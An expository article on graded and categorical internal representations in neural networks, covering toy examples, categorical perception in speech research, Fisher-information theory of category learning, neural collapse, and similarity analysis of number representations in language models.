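# Graded and categorical internal representations in neural networks

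## What graded and categorical mean inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers. The output is often a category. For example, a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "not spam", and a language model picks one word from a vocabulary of many thousands. The numbers computed in between can encode matters of degree, such as how warm a described day is, how likely an event is, or how close a case is to the border between two classes. A representation is graded if it varies with such quantities, and categorical if it separates classes but hardly varies among members of the same class. A network can have both kinds at once, and its output rarely shows which kind produced it, so researchers have to examine the numbers to find out.

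### From activations to one output

Networks compute in layers, each of which uses the previous layer's numbers to compute new ones. The list of numbers at one layer, for one input, is an activation vector. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes one activation vector per token position at every layer. Each vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. Treating it as a point in a space with that many dimensions lets us measure how far apart two inputs are and in which direction they differ.

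Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a running total at each token position. This total is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its update in one line:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term is computed from the position's own vector. Layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a magnitude that an early layer wrote can still be there when a later layer adds a class. A layer can also erase what an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative, so the paper slightly overstates the case when it takes addition to ensure that information survives.

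The simplest way for the stream to carry a property is along a direction. If v is a vector of length one, the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. That number could rise steadily with temperature, for example, while the rest of h can carry other information. Some quantities follow a curve instead. All components read from and write to the same stream, so an investigator who finds a direction at one layer can also study it at others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on this.

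At the last layer the model turns its vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), write the logit as the product of the final residual state with a column of numbers that belongs to the token. Each word thus has its own direction, and the logit measures how far the final state reaches along it. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

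p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all tokens j

If the logit for "hot" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "cold", and all other outputs have negligible probability, "hot" has a probability of 0.60. If the difference is 4, the probability is 0.98.

Up to this point, a small change in the activations makes a small change in the probabilities. The jump comes when a program picks one token. It can sample from the distribution, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), or always take the most probable token. If it always takes the most probable token, the model prints "hot" every time, whether the probability of "hot" is 0.60 or 0.98. If it samples, the model prints "hot" in about six runs out of ten at 0.60, so the probability shows only over many runs.

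### A thermometer with two words

A toy case shows how little a categorical answer reveals. Take a single unit, that is, one entry of an activation vector, whose activation a rises with the temperature T in degrees Celsius:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − 22)/s))

This S-shaped curve, called the sigmoid, rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at 22 degrees, and s controls how gradually it rises. A threshold after the unit outputs "hot" if a exceeds 0.5 and "cold" otherwise.

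| Temperature | Activation, gentle unit (s = 5) | Activation, steep unit (s = 0.5) | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.35 | 0.00 | cold |
| 21 | 0.45 | 0.12 | cold |
| 23 | 0.55 | 0.88 | hot |
| 25 | 0.65 | 1.00 | hot |
| 34 | 0.92 | 1.00 | hot |

At any given temperature, both units lead to the same word. In the gentle unit, going from 21 to 23 degrees crosses the boundary and changes the activation by 0.10. Going from 23 to 25 stays on the "hot" side and also changes it by 0.10. This is a graded code, and no internal state before the threshold stands for "hot". The activation at 23 degrees is much closer to the one at 21 than to the one at 34. Someone who saw only the activations would have no good reason to divide the scale at 0.5 rather than 0.7, because the division comes from the threshold.

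In the steep unit, the same two steps change the activation by 0.76 and 0.12. Most inputs produce activations in one of two tight clusters, with few in between, which is close to a categorical code.

Within-category information is the information about degree that activations still carry once the category is known. The gentle unit has plenty of it, because among the "hot" inputs an activation of 0.65 still corresponds to 25 degrees and 0.92 to 34. In information theory, this quantity is I(a; T | C), the mutual information between activation and temperature given the category C, and it would be zero for a perfectly categorical code. That definition should not be applied too strictly, because even the steep unit's curve never goes completely flat, so with unlimited precision one could recover any temperature from it. Real networks have limited precision. In the common half-precision format,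 which stores each number in 16 bits, the steep unit's activation rounds to exactly 1 for every temperature above roughly 26 degrees, so those temperatures can no longer be distinguished.

The same activation vector can contain both a unit whose response changes gradually and one whose response changes sharply, or both a graded direction and a categorical one. Finding one kind of code therefore does not rule out the other.

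### Four places where the jump can sit

In the toy case with the gentle unit, the jump from cold to hot happens in the output. Such a jump could also happen in the world, the input format or the internal code, and these cases are easy to confuse.

Some properties are discrete. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives the example of the English choice between "is" and "are", which has no intermediate options. Reference is also discrete. A Nobel laureate and a Florida judge are both named Elizabeth Blackburn, but no one is partly one and partly the other. Word meaning is less clear-cut, since nobody can say exactly where "fast" stops and "swift" starts. Even grammar has unclear cases, such as "a group of students", which takes either "is" or "are". A network with two tight clusters for singular and plural may only be reflecting the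 discreteness of the property it represents. Temperature, by contrast, is continuous, although language divides it into "hot" and "cold".

The input format can add a jump that the quantity lacks. The step from 9 to 10 is no bigger than the step from 8 to 9, but it adds a character, and in the language models Gemma and Qwen it also adds a token. In Llama-3, 9 and 10 are each a single token, so only the written form changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, used these differences to separate spelling from meaning, and found extra internal distance at 10 but none at the border between hot and cold, where 21 and 23 have the same token pattern. A language model receives temperatures as arbitrary token numbers rather than magnitudes, so any smooth ordering of "19", "21" and "23" in its activations comes from training.

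The internal code can itself change abruptly, as in the steep unit, and training on categories can produce such a jump by making the representations of a class's members more similar. The output is discrete whenever a program selects one token, and coarser still when the question allows only two answers. A model that must reply "hot" or "cold" will give categorical replies whether its activations are graded or categorical.

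### Identification and discrimination

Psychologists faced this problem with human listeners long before it arose with networks, and later researchers borrowed their two tests. The consonants /b/ and /p/ differ mainly in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal folds starting to vibrate. *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022) puts a typical /b/ at about 0 milliseconds, a typical /p/ at about 40 and the boundary at about 20. Experimenters can synthesise a continuum of sounds in small steps along this range.

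In an identification task, the listener hears one sound and labels it /b/ or /p/. In a discrimination task, the listener tells two sounds apart without naming either. In the usual version, called ABX, the listener hears two different sounds, A and B, then a third, X, and says which of the first two it matches. Liberman, Harris, Hoffman and Griffith (1957), in *The discrimination of speech sounds within and across phoneme boundaries*, found that listeners discriminate better between sounds on opposite sides of a phoneme boundary than between sounds that differ by a similar amount but belong to one category. This pattern became known as categorical perception.

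McMurray (2022) reports in *The myth of categorical perception* that speech researchers widely regard the effect as an artifact of task demands. The interpretation many researchers held for decades, that listeners discard the acoustic detail early and hear only the category, no longer holds up. Part of the problem is that in ABX the listener has to remember A and B until X arrives. A memory of a sound probably fades faster than a memory of its label, so the listener may end up comparing labels. Apfelbaum and colleagues cite a comparison of several discrimination tasks in which the task with the lightest memory load produced good discrimination that was unrelated to the category boundary. The effect disappeared for colours, which an experimenter can show side by side.

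Identification has a different weakness, which it shares with the toy thermometer. Listeners usually switch sharply from /b/ to /p/ along the continuum, but Apfelbaum and colleagues show that a sharp switch can arise in at least three ways. The encoding may be categorical from the start. The listener may instead encode the sound in fine detail and then apply a rigid cut at 20 milliseconds, as the threshold does to the gentle unit. Or even the sense of category may be graded, but the listener gives the more probable answer each time, so a sound that seems 60 per cent /b/ always comes out as /b/. A language model that always prints its most probable token does the same thing. A gradual switch is no easier to interpret, because it can come from a categorical listener with noisy hearing or from a graded listener who answers /b/ on 60 per cent of trials for that sound, as a model does when it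 samples its tokens.

Measurements that do not depend on the final answer give a clearer picture. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment in which listeners chose between pictures of a beach and a peach while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked more at the peach when the voice onset time was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, even on trials where they went on to click the beach. Their eye movements therefore reflected within-category information, a difference in degree between sounds that received the same answer.

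In *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, Beach, Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues (2021) recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 24 adults who heard ten steps between "ba" and "da". The participants heard the sounds once while attending to something else and once while labelling each one. Simple classifiers could identify from the recordings which syllable a listener had reported. At about the same time, the recordings also reflected how ambiguous the sound was, and labelling the sounds did not make the patterns more categorical. At least for isolated syllables, then, the brain can sort a sound into a category while retaining finer detail about it.

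### Three questions for an investigator

An investigator can run something like a discrimination test on a network by measuring the distance between two activation vectors, with no listener whose memory could affect the result. But a measurable difference may have no effect on what the network does. There are therefore three separate questions: whether the activations encode degree, whether they encode category, and whether later computation uses either one.

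*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. It reviews what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" and distinguishes four properties. An internal state can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, the information can be in a usable format, and the system can actually use it. The output of the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing before anything can act on it. Researchers often test for a usable format by asking whether a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property. A rat's brain might pass that test for the texture of a maze wall, even if the texture is of no use for finding the food. And information can be both useful and usable and still have no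 effect on behaviour. Baker and colleagues think different research projects need different notions of representation, and they do not require that the system use the information in every case. That seems right, as long as a study that has shown only that information is present does not claim that the system uses it.

The gentle thermometer unit encodes degree. It also encodes category in the weak sense that anyone who knows the cut is at 0.5 can recover "hot" or "cold" without error, even though its code is not categorical. The threshold uses only which side of the cut a is on. If we attach a fan whose speed follows a, the machine uses the degree too, although the unit itself has not changed. Measuring the unit alone therefore cannot show whether the degree is used, so we need evidence about what happens downstream. For a state to be the label of a category, the category's members must also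 share it, and later computation must read it as that category.

### Boleda's synthesis

Since the middle of the twentieth century, linguists and cognitive scientists have argued over whether discrete symbols or continuous vectors model language better. Boleda thinks language models combine the two kinds of coding and move between them as a task requires. She therefore disagrees with two reactions to the models that come out of this debate. Some people take the models' success as proof that continuous vectors are the better model, while others dismiss the models as engineering with no bearing on the theory of language.

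Part of Boleda's case concerns what a network's components allow. A sigmoid's output is graded when its input is near 0 and almost binary when its input is far from 0. The rest concerns what trained models do. Boleda counts coding as near-discrete when a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. In an older translation network, altering one neuron at the word "supported" changed the French verb from past to present, and altering another changed a Spanish phrase from feminine to masculine. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, a group of attention heads completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's vectors are continuous, but the heads carry out a procedure that can be described in one sentence. Some detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and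 others copy the name that remains.

Defenders of the continuous view can object that networks spread functions across many components. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, back-up heads partly took over, and another team estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things. Boleda accepts this but replies that the other 10 per cent specialised although nothing forced them to. Her best evidence against those who see only engineering is that near-discrete coding appears mostly in grammar and related areas, where symbolic theories have always done well. As she acknowledges, interpretability researchers have also searched hardest in grammar, so this evidence deserves some caution.

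Her definition, which she herself calls fuzzy, has a bigger problem because it tests whether a small, interpretable part produces the behavior, not whether the code is graded or categorical. The gentle thermometer unit easily passes her test, since it is a single unit that handles a single property and altering it changes the printed word, yet its code is graded. A code with two tight clusters could fail because it is spread over thousands of entries. The French verb doesn't show which kind of code the neuron uses, because the translation has to come out in one tense or another whatever value the neuron takes. Her examples are good evidence that language models do some local, rule-like work on grammar. Testing whether the underlying activations represent degree would require inputs that differ by degree and measurements taken before the model picks a word.

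## What training on categories does to graded information

Image classifiers are well suited to testing how training on categories affects graded information, because their training data fix the categories in advance and an experimenter can generate images that lie between two of them. Training makes activations less sensitive to differences within a class and more sensitive to differences near the boundaries. A good deal of within-class information usually remains, even though training rewards a classifier only for naming the right class.

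### What the loss function rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. The loss on one image is −ln g, where g is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive what this does to the layers before the output. They treat the input, its category Y and the activations R of the last hidden layer as random variables. They also assume that the activations are slightly noisy and that the classes overlap, so that some inputs could belong to more than one. Slightly rearranged, their formula for the average loss is:

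average loss = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + D

H(Y), the entropy of the categories, measures how hard the category is to guess before seeing the input, and it depends only on the data. I(Y; R) is the mutual information between category and activations. D measures how far the output probabilities are, on average, from P(y|r), the true probability of each category given the activations. Training can therefore lower the loss only if the output layer brings D closer to zero or the earlier layers raise I(Y; R).

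Plain cross-entropy neither rewards nor penalizes information about degree that has no bearing on the category, so this information can stay in the activations wherever it doesn't interfere with classification. The information bottleneck, a training principle from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, does penalize it, because the activations should carry as little information about the input as they can while preserving the category.

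The next step is to find out where along a continuum the activations should be most sensitive. Suppose that the relevant differences between inputs come down to one quantity x, such as how far a handwritten digit looks like a "9" rather than a "4". For a layer with many units and little noise, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal obtain:

I(Y; R) ≈ I(Y; X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

F_code(x) is the neural Fisher information. It measures how strongly the activations respond to a small change in x, relative to the noise. No unbiased estimate of x from the activations can have a variance below 1/F_code(x), so a high value means that the activations pin x down precisely. F_cat(x) is the categorical Fisher information, which measures how fast the class probabilities change with x:

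F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x), with the sum over all classes y

Here P′(y|x) is the slope of the probability of class y at x, and the integral is the information about the category that the noise destroys. An error in x loses the most information where a small shift would change the likely class, and very little deep inside a class. If the network could be infinitely sensitive everywhere, the integral would vanish. Real networks have limits on their activations and weights, so they can do best by concentrating sensitivity where F_cat is large.

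How strongly F_code should concentrate near the boundary depends on which quantity is limited. If the limit is on the total information the activations carry about x, the best F_code is proportional to F_cat. If the limit is on the average value of F_code, the best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat, which gives a flatter profile. In both cases, F_code peaks near the boundary and stays above zero wherever the class probabilities change at all.

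### Two overlapping classes

A small example shows how much sensitivity this leaves inside a class. Take two equally common classes whose members follow normal distributions along x, with means −1 and +1 and a variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability p that an input at x belongs to the upper class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

This is a sigmoid, like the curves of the thermometer units, and its slope is p′ = 2p(1 − p). The slope for the lower class is the same with the opposite sign, so the sum over both classes is:

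F_cat = p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p) = p′² / (p(1 − p)) = 4p(1 − p)

| x | p | F_cat | Square root of F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (centre of the upper class) | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last two columns show the best F_code under each limit, as a share of its value at the boundary. At the centre of the upper class, the activations should still have between 42 and 65 per cent of the Fisher information they have at the boundary. Sensitivity drops to a small fraction of its boundary value only among extreme members, whose class is almost never in doubt.

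These two classes overlap a lot, with about 16 per cent of each on the wrong side of the boundary. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 cuts that share to about 2 per cent, and F_cat becomes 16 at the boundary and only 0.02 at the class centre. The same rule therefore prescribes something like the gentle thermometer unit when classes are easy to confuse and something like the steep one when they are not. The overlap between a classifier's classes is thus the first thing to check when predicting how categorical its activations will be.

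F_cat peaks exactly on the boundary only if the two classes have the same variance. The general formula for two classes is F_cat = p(1 − p) · L′(x)², where L is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). When the variances are equal, L has a constant slope, so F_cat is highest where p(1 − p) is, at p = 0.5. When they differ, L gets steeper towards the broader class. Because p(1 − p) is almost flat near the boundary, the steeper slope outweighs the small drop in p(1 − p), and the peak shifts towards the broader class.

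Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plot one case with class means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. Their formulas put the boundary at −0.09 and the peak of F_cat at about 0.01. F_cat is only about 4 per cent higher at the peak than at the boundary, so a continuum with coarse steps would not reveal the shift. The shift can become large if one class is much more spread out than the other. A peak slightly to one side of the point where the output switches is therefore not a reason to reject a boundary effect.

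All of this describes a network that has adapted to the full distribution of the data, whereas real networks learn from a finite sample. The formula for I(Y; R) also holds only for wide layers with little noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary trained networks behave this way.

### From "4" to "9"

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, had already looked for the peak in networks trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. To make continua from one digit to another, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They took the codes of two test images, moved from one to the other in equal steps and rebuilt an image at each step. The results look like plausible digits all the way along, whereas blending a "4" and a "9" pixel by pixel would only lay one over the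 other.

They then fed the images to a separate network trained to name the digits and compared the activations of neighbouring images. Their measure was the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the activation vectors that one layer computes for two neighbouring images. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, and the normalisation makes layers of different sizes comparable.

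The first experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a continuum of 16 images from a "4" to a "9", two digits that classifiers often confuse. Before training, the distance between the network's representations of neighbouring images was roughly the same along the whole continuum. After training, it peaked clearly where the output switched from "4" to "9", and the second layer's representation was more categorical than the first's. The untrained network is an important control because equal steps in the autoencoder's code may not produce equal steps in the image. A peak caused by the images alone should also have appeared before training.

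A result from a single continuum could be a fluke, so they repeated the test on many. They paired 100 test images of each digit with 100 of every other, which gave 4,500 pairs, and generated a continuum of 50 images for each pair. They kept a continuum only if the probabilities of its two end digits added up to more than 0.95 at every step and the boundary was not too close to either end. The first condition removed continua that passed through a third digit, and 1,650 continua met both. They aligned these at the point where the two probabilities crossed and averaged the distances. In a network with three hidden layers, the average distance peaked at the boundary in every layer, and the peak grew from layer to layer. The selection favours pairs of digits that blend smoothly, so the result applies best to classes that border on each other.

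The effect of depth was even clearer in a network that classified images as cats or dogs. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made a loop of images from a dog to a cat, to a second cat, to a second dog and back to the first, so it included changes both within and between classes. In the first convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, the largest differences came from a tongue sticking out. The last convolutional layers still separated different dogs, but the differences peaked between dog and cat. In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the cat-dog boundary were far apart. An investigator who measures only that layer could therefore conclude that the network discards graded information, even though slightly earlier layers still carry it.

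They also trained networks on MNIST without dropout, a technique that adds random noise to activations during training. Categories still became more distinct with depth, though slightly less steeply. This suggests the effect does not depend on deliberately adding the noise the theory assumes.

In their 2025 paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal computed the neural Fisher information itself for a "4" to "9" continuum of 31 images, averaged over ten training runs. It also peaked at the boundary, and the cosine distance had almost exactly the same shape, apart from an overall scale. Both quantities grow with the square of a small step, whereas straight-line distance grows with the step itself, so it makes the same effect look weaker. If vectors keep the same length, a step whose cosine distance is 7 per cent of the boundary value has a straight-line distance of about 27 per cent of the boundary value.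 Two studies that use different distances can therefore reach different conclusions about how categorical a layer is, even if its activations are the same.

Remembered labels are the usual explanation for the peak in human listeners, but they cannot explain the peak in the networks. The theory offers another explanation. It also predicts that sensitivity within a category is reduced but not eliminated, which fits the finding that listeners can tell some sounds within a category apart. This agreement does not establish what caused the effect in any particular speech experiment.

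A peak in sensitivity also doesn't prove that a code is categorical. The gentle thermometer unit has a graded code, but it still changes fastest at the boundary, about three times as fast at 22 degrees as at 34. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the responses of single units along a continuum from "1" to "7", many rose or fell smoothly and were steepest in the transition region. A graded code with a peak keeps more sensitivity on either side of it than a nearly categorical code does.

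### Neural collapse

Some classifiers go much further than the overlapping classes in the example suggest. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, covering seven datasets and three standard architectures, and kept training them after they had practically stopped making errors on their training images. In the last hidden layer they observed a pattern they called neural collapse. As training goes on, four things happen together:

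- The activations for each class converge on a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), so three classes end up 120 degrees apart and ten classes about 96.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

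In the limit, the last layer would be perfectly categorical. Any two images of dogs would have identical activations there, and no probe could recover from them which dog was larger or looked more like a cat.

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse in the last hidden layer, on images the network had trained on. They gave every class the same number of training images and did not augment the data with altered copies. They trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data and counted the final phase from the point where training accuracy reached 99.9 per cent, or 99.6 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

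This last condition helps reconcile neural collapse with the Fisher information argument. In that argument, classes overlap, so the best output for an ambiguous input is an intermediate probability. But each image in a finite training set has only one label, and a large enough network can fit every label. Its loss then keeps falling as its outputs approach 0 and 1, even after it stops making errors. The training set contains no images partway between a "4" and a "9", but a network whose activations change continuously with its input must pass through intermediate states between the two class means. A network could therefore collapse on its training images and still produce graded activations along a continuum of images between the two classes, with most of the change occurring in a narrow stretch near the boundary.

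The evidence is mixed on whether collapse carries over to new images. Galanti and colleagues reported in 2021 that it carries over to test images and to new classes. But Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that a ResNet-18, a common image network, did not collapse on test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also found settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones.

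Collapse is often far from complete, even on training images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites the original measurements, where the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet, even with only 600 images per class. A ratio above 1 means that images of the same class differ from each other more than the class means do. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked a similar measure while training an image network, ResNet-50, on two datasets and a text network, BERT-Base, on two others. The measure fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed fairly constant, and the paper found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard training run.

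A low training loss does not show how far within-class variance has declined in a particular network. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses this decline separately from the convergence of the loss, which allows for the two happening at different times. An investigator has to measure the variance directly, at the layer in question and preferably on held-out inputs.

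### Finer classes under a coarse label

Even a tiny variance can hold a lot of information. Suppose two classes are 1 unit apart in activation space, and one of them contains two kinds of image whose activations are 0.01 apart. If the activations of each kind have a standard deviation of 0.001, the two kinds are ten standard deviations apart and easy to separate. Yet the variance within that class is only about 0.0001 of the variance between the classes, the same order as the figure for MNIST, so a measure of collapse would barely register it.

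Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this kind of structure in trained networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, and cats with ships. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it converged, and confirmed neural collapse into five clusters using the usual measures. Within each cluster, images of the same original class were still closer to each other than to images of the other class.

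To find out how much of the original distinction survived, they had an algorithm split each cluster in two on a two-dimensional map of the activations, without using the original labels. They used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the full activations, and tested it on new images against the true ten classes. The classifier was right more than 93 per cent of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The method did require knowing in advance that each cluster contained two classes. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

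The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. When Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, the activations first formed ten clusters that matched the images, then moved towards twenty that matched the labels. Traces of the original ten remained at the end. So the structure of the images dominates the activations early in training, and the labels later reshape them without necessarily erasing that structure.

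How much of this information survives depends on which classes share a label. Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, whose members are related in meaning, and found much weaker separation. Bicycles were mixed with motorcycles, although both stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. The members separated much better when the researchers formed the 20 groups at random. The 93 per cent figure therefore comes from a favourable case, as an airplane and a dog have little in common besides the label.

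In the experiments with five labels, ResNet and DenseNet networks kept the fine structure, but VGG networks did not. Some settings of the learning rate and weight decay also preserved it better than others. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, gradient descent can keep two clusters of inputs with the same label separate. The proof does not establish that every trained classifier does this.

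These experiments are suggestive but indirect evidence of graded representation. The researchers recovered finer categories, and a cluster that splits into two tight groups might contain no information about degree. The CIFAR-100 result is more direct, because the distance between two kinds of image depended on how similar they were. A direct test would take members of one class that differ by known amounts and train a probe to recover those amounts. The experiments also do not show that the network uses the fine structure. Its task does not require it to distinguish airplanes from dogs, since it gives both the same answer.

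### What output probabilities retain

The output probabilities carry some graded information that is lost if only the winning class is read. In the formula for the average loss, D is zero when the output for each class equals P(y|r), so the best output gives each class its actual probability given r, even though every training label is all or nothing.

Suppose that 100 images produce the same activations, and that 70 are labeled "4" and 30 are labeled "9". An output of 0.70 for "4" gives an average loss of 0.61. An output of 0.99 gives 1.39, because the loss on the 30 images labeled "9" is much larger. The printed answer is "4" in both cases, but only the first output reflects how similar the images are to nines.

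With more than two classes, the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information as well. If an image of a "4" gets 0.95 for "4", 0.04 for "9" and 0.0001 for "0", the output reflects that it resembles a "9" far more than a "0". The softmax function preserves these comparisons exactly, since the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

ln(p(9) / p(0)) = z(9) − z(0)

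Ten probabilities thus determine nine independent differences between logits.

Complete neural collapse would remove this information for the training images. The class means would be equally far apart and the output weights would line up with them, so all wrong classes would get the same probability. A ten-class network that gave 0.91 to "4" would give 0.01 to each other digit, even if the image looked like a 9. Papyan and colleagues also note that, at the limit, no two classes are more easily confused than any others. The outputs reflect similarity between classes only to the extent that a network stops short of that limit.

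Even without collapse, output probabilities reflect degree only where degree changes how likely each class is. For example, if a classifier learns "hot" and "cold" from many people's judgements, its best output at each temperature is the share of people who would say "hot". If 60 per cent say so at 23 degrees and everyone does at 30 and at 34, the output separates 23 from 30 but not 30 from 34. The activations before the output might still separate all three, so flat probabilities are weak evidence that a network has lost information about degree.

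The probabilities of a real network can also be wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out that a network may classify well before it has learned to estimate probabilities well, because choosing the most likely class is easier. An output of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9" shows that, for the output layer, the activations lie between the two classes, but it does not show that 40 per cent of such images are nines.

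### Why language models do not fully collapse

Language models also learn by minimising cross-entropy, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Complete collapse is much harder to reach than in an image classifier, because the same words can lead to different continuations. Even a perfect model has to spread its probability over several tokens, and the right spread varies with the context. After "The soup was too", the word "hot" competes with "salty", and after "It was 34 degrees and" it competes with "humid". If all contexts followed by "hot" produced the same final activations, the model would predict the same alternatives after each.

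Two studies measured how close language models come to neural collapse, and their results appear to conflict. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of models trained to predict the next token and found that signs of neural collapse become stronger as models get larger and train for longer. Stronger signs also correlated with better performance on new text, even among models of the same size. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) divided the variance of activations in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into three parts. Differences between contexts that share a token made up 79 to 91 per cent of the total in 13 of the models and 69 per cent in the other. Differences between tokens of the same broad category made up another 4 to 13 per cent, and differences between the categories made up the small remainder.

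These findings are compatible, because a measure can move towards collapse as models grow and still be a long way from it. But they conflict if the trend in the first study is taken to mean that larger models will eventually collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* rejects the idea that the remaining variation is noise that more scale or training should remove. Its evidence is that the share of variance due to broad categories hardly changes across a hundredfold range of model sizes, and that, when tokens are divided into ten categories, about 60 per cent of the models' loss concerns the choice between tokens within a category. The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, so the measurements do not cover the largest current systems. But larger models must still predict different alternatives in different contexts.

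Contexts that share a token differ in topic, grammar and much else, and all of these differences contribute to the variance within tokens. The large share of variance within tokens therefore does not mean that most of a language model's activations represent matters of degree. That variance could easily include a graded code for temperature or likelihood, but to find out whether a model has one, an investigator has to vary that quantity in small steps and hold the rest of the text fixed.

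## Testing for a category boundary with distances between activations

If a network represents a quantity with a category boundary, two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary should be further apart in activation space than their difference in quantity predicts. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested this in image classifiers by measuring the distance between neighbouring images on a continuum. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distances between all pairs of inputs and tests which of several hypotheses best predicts them. RSA suits language models because their inputs are separate words and numerals.

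### The procedure

For numbers, the analysis has five steps:

1. Choose a series of numbers that crosses the suspected boundary, and a control series that does not.
2. Place each number in several carrier sentences, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and record the activation vector at one fixed position, for example the number's last token. Average the vectors over the sentences, so that the wording of any one sentence matters less.
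3. Compute the distance between every two averages, separately for each layer.
4. Write down the distances that each hypothesis predicts.
5. Correlate the predicted distances with the measured ones.

The three main hypotheses are:

continuous: d(x, y) = |ln x − ln y|

categorical: d(x, y) = 0 if x and y are in the same category, and 1 if they are not

mixed: d(x, y) = |ln x − ln y|, plus a constant λ if x and y are in different categories

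The continuous model uses logarithms because language models seem to represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, with 1 and 2 about as far apart as 10 and 20. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that log distances fitted the activations of a Llama and a Mistral model better than ordinary differences at all 16 later layers examined.

With λ set to 1, the models predict these distances for 8, 9, 10 and 11:

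| Pair | Continuous | Categorical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.105 | 1 | 1.105 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 9 and 11 | 0.201 | 1 | 1.201 |
| 8 and 10 | 0.223 | 1 | 1.223 |
| 8 and 11 | 0.318 | 1 | 1.318 |

The mixed model adds 1 to the distance between every pair that crosses the boundary between 9 and 10. Of the three steps between neighbours, it therefore lengthens only the one from 9 to 10.

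Researchers usually compare predicted and measured distances with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which depends only on the order of the distances and is 1 when both sets have the same order. The continuous and mixed models put the six pairs in almost the same order, with only 8–9 and 9–10 swapped, so their predictions correlate at 0.94. If a network's distances matched the mixed column exactly, the mixed model would score 1 and the continuous model 0.94. The gain would be only 0.06, even though the network's step from 9 to 10 was more than nine times as long as its step from 8 to 9.

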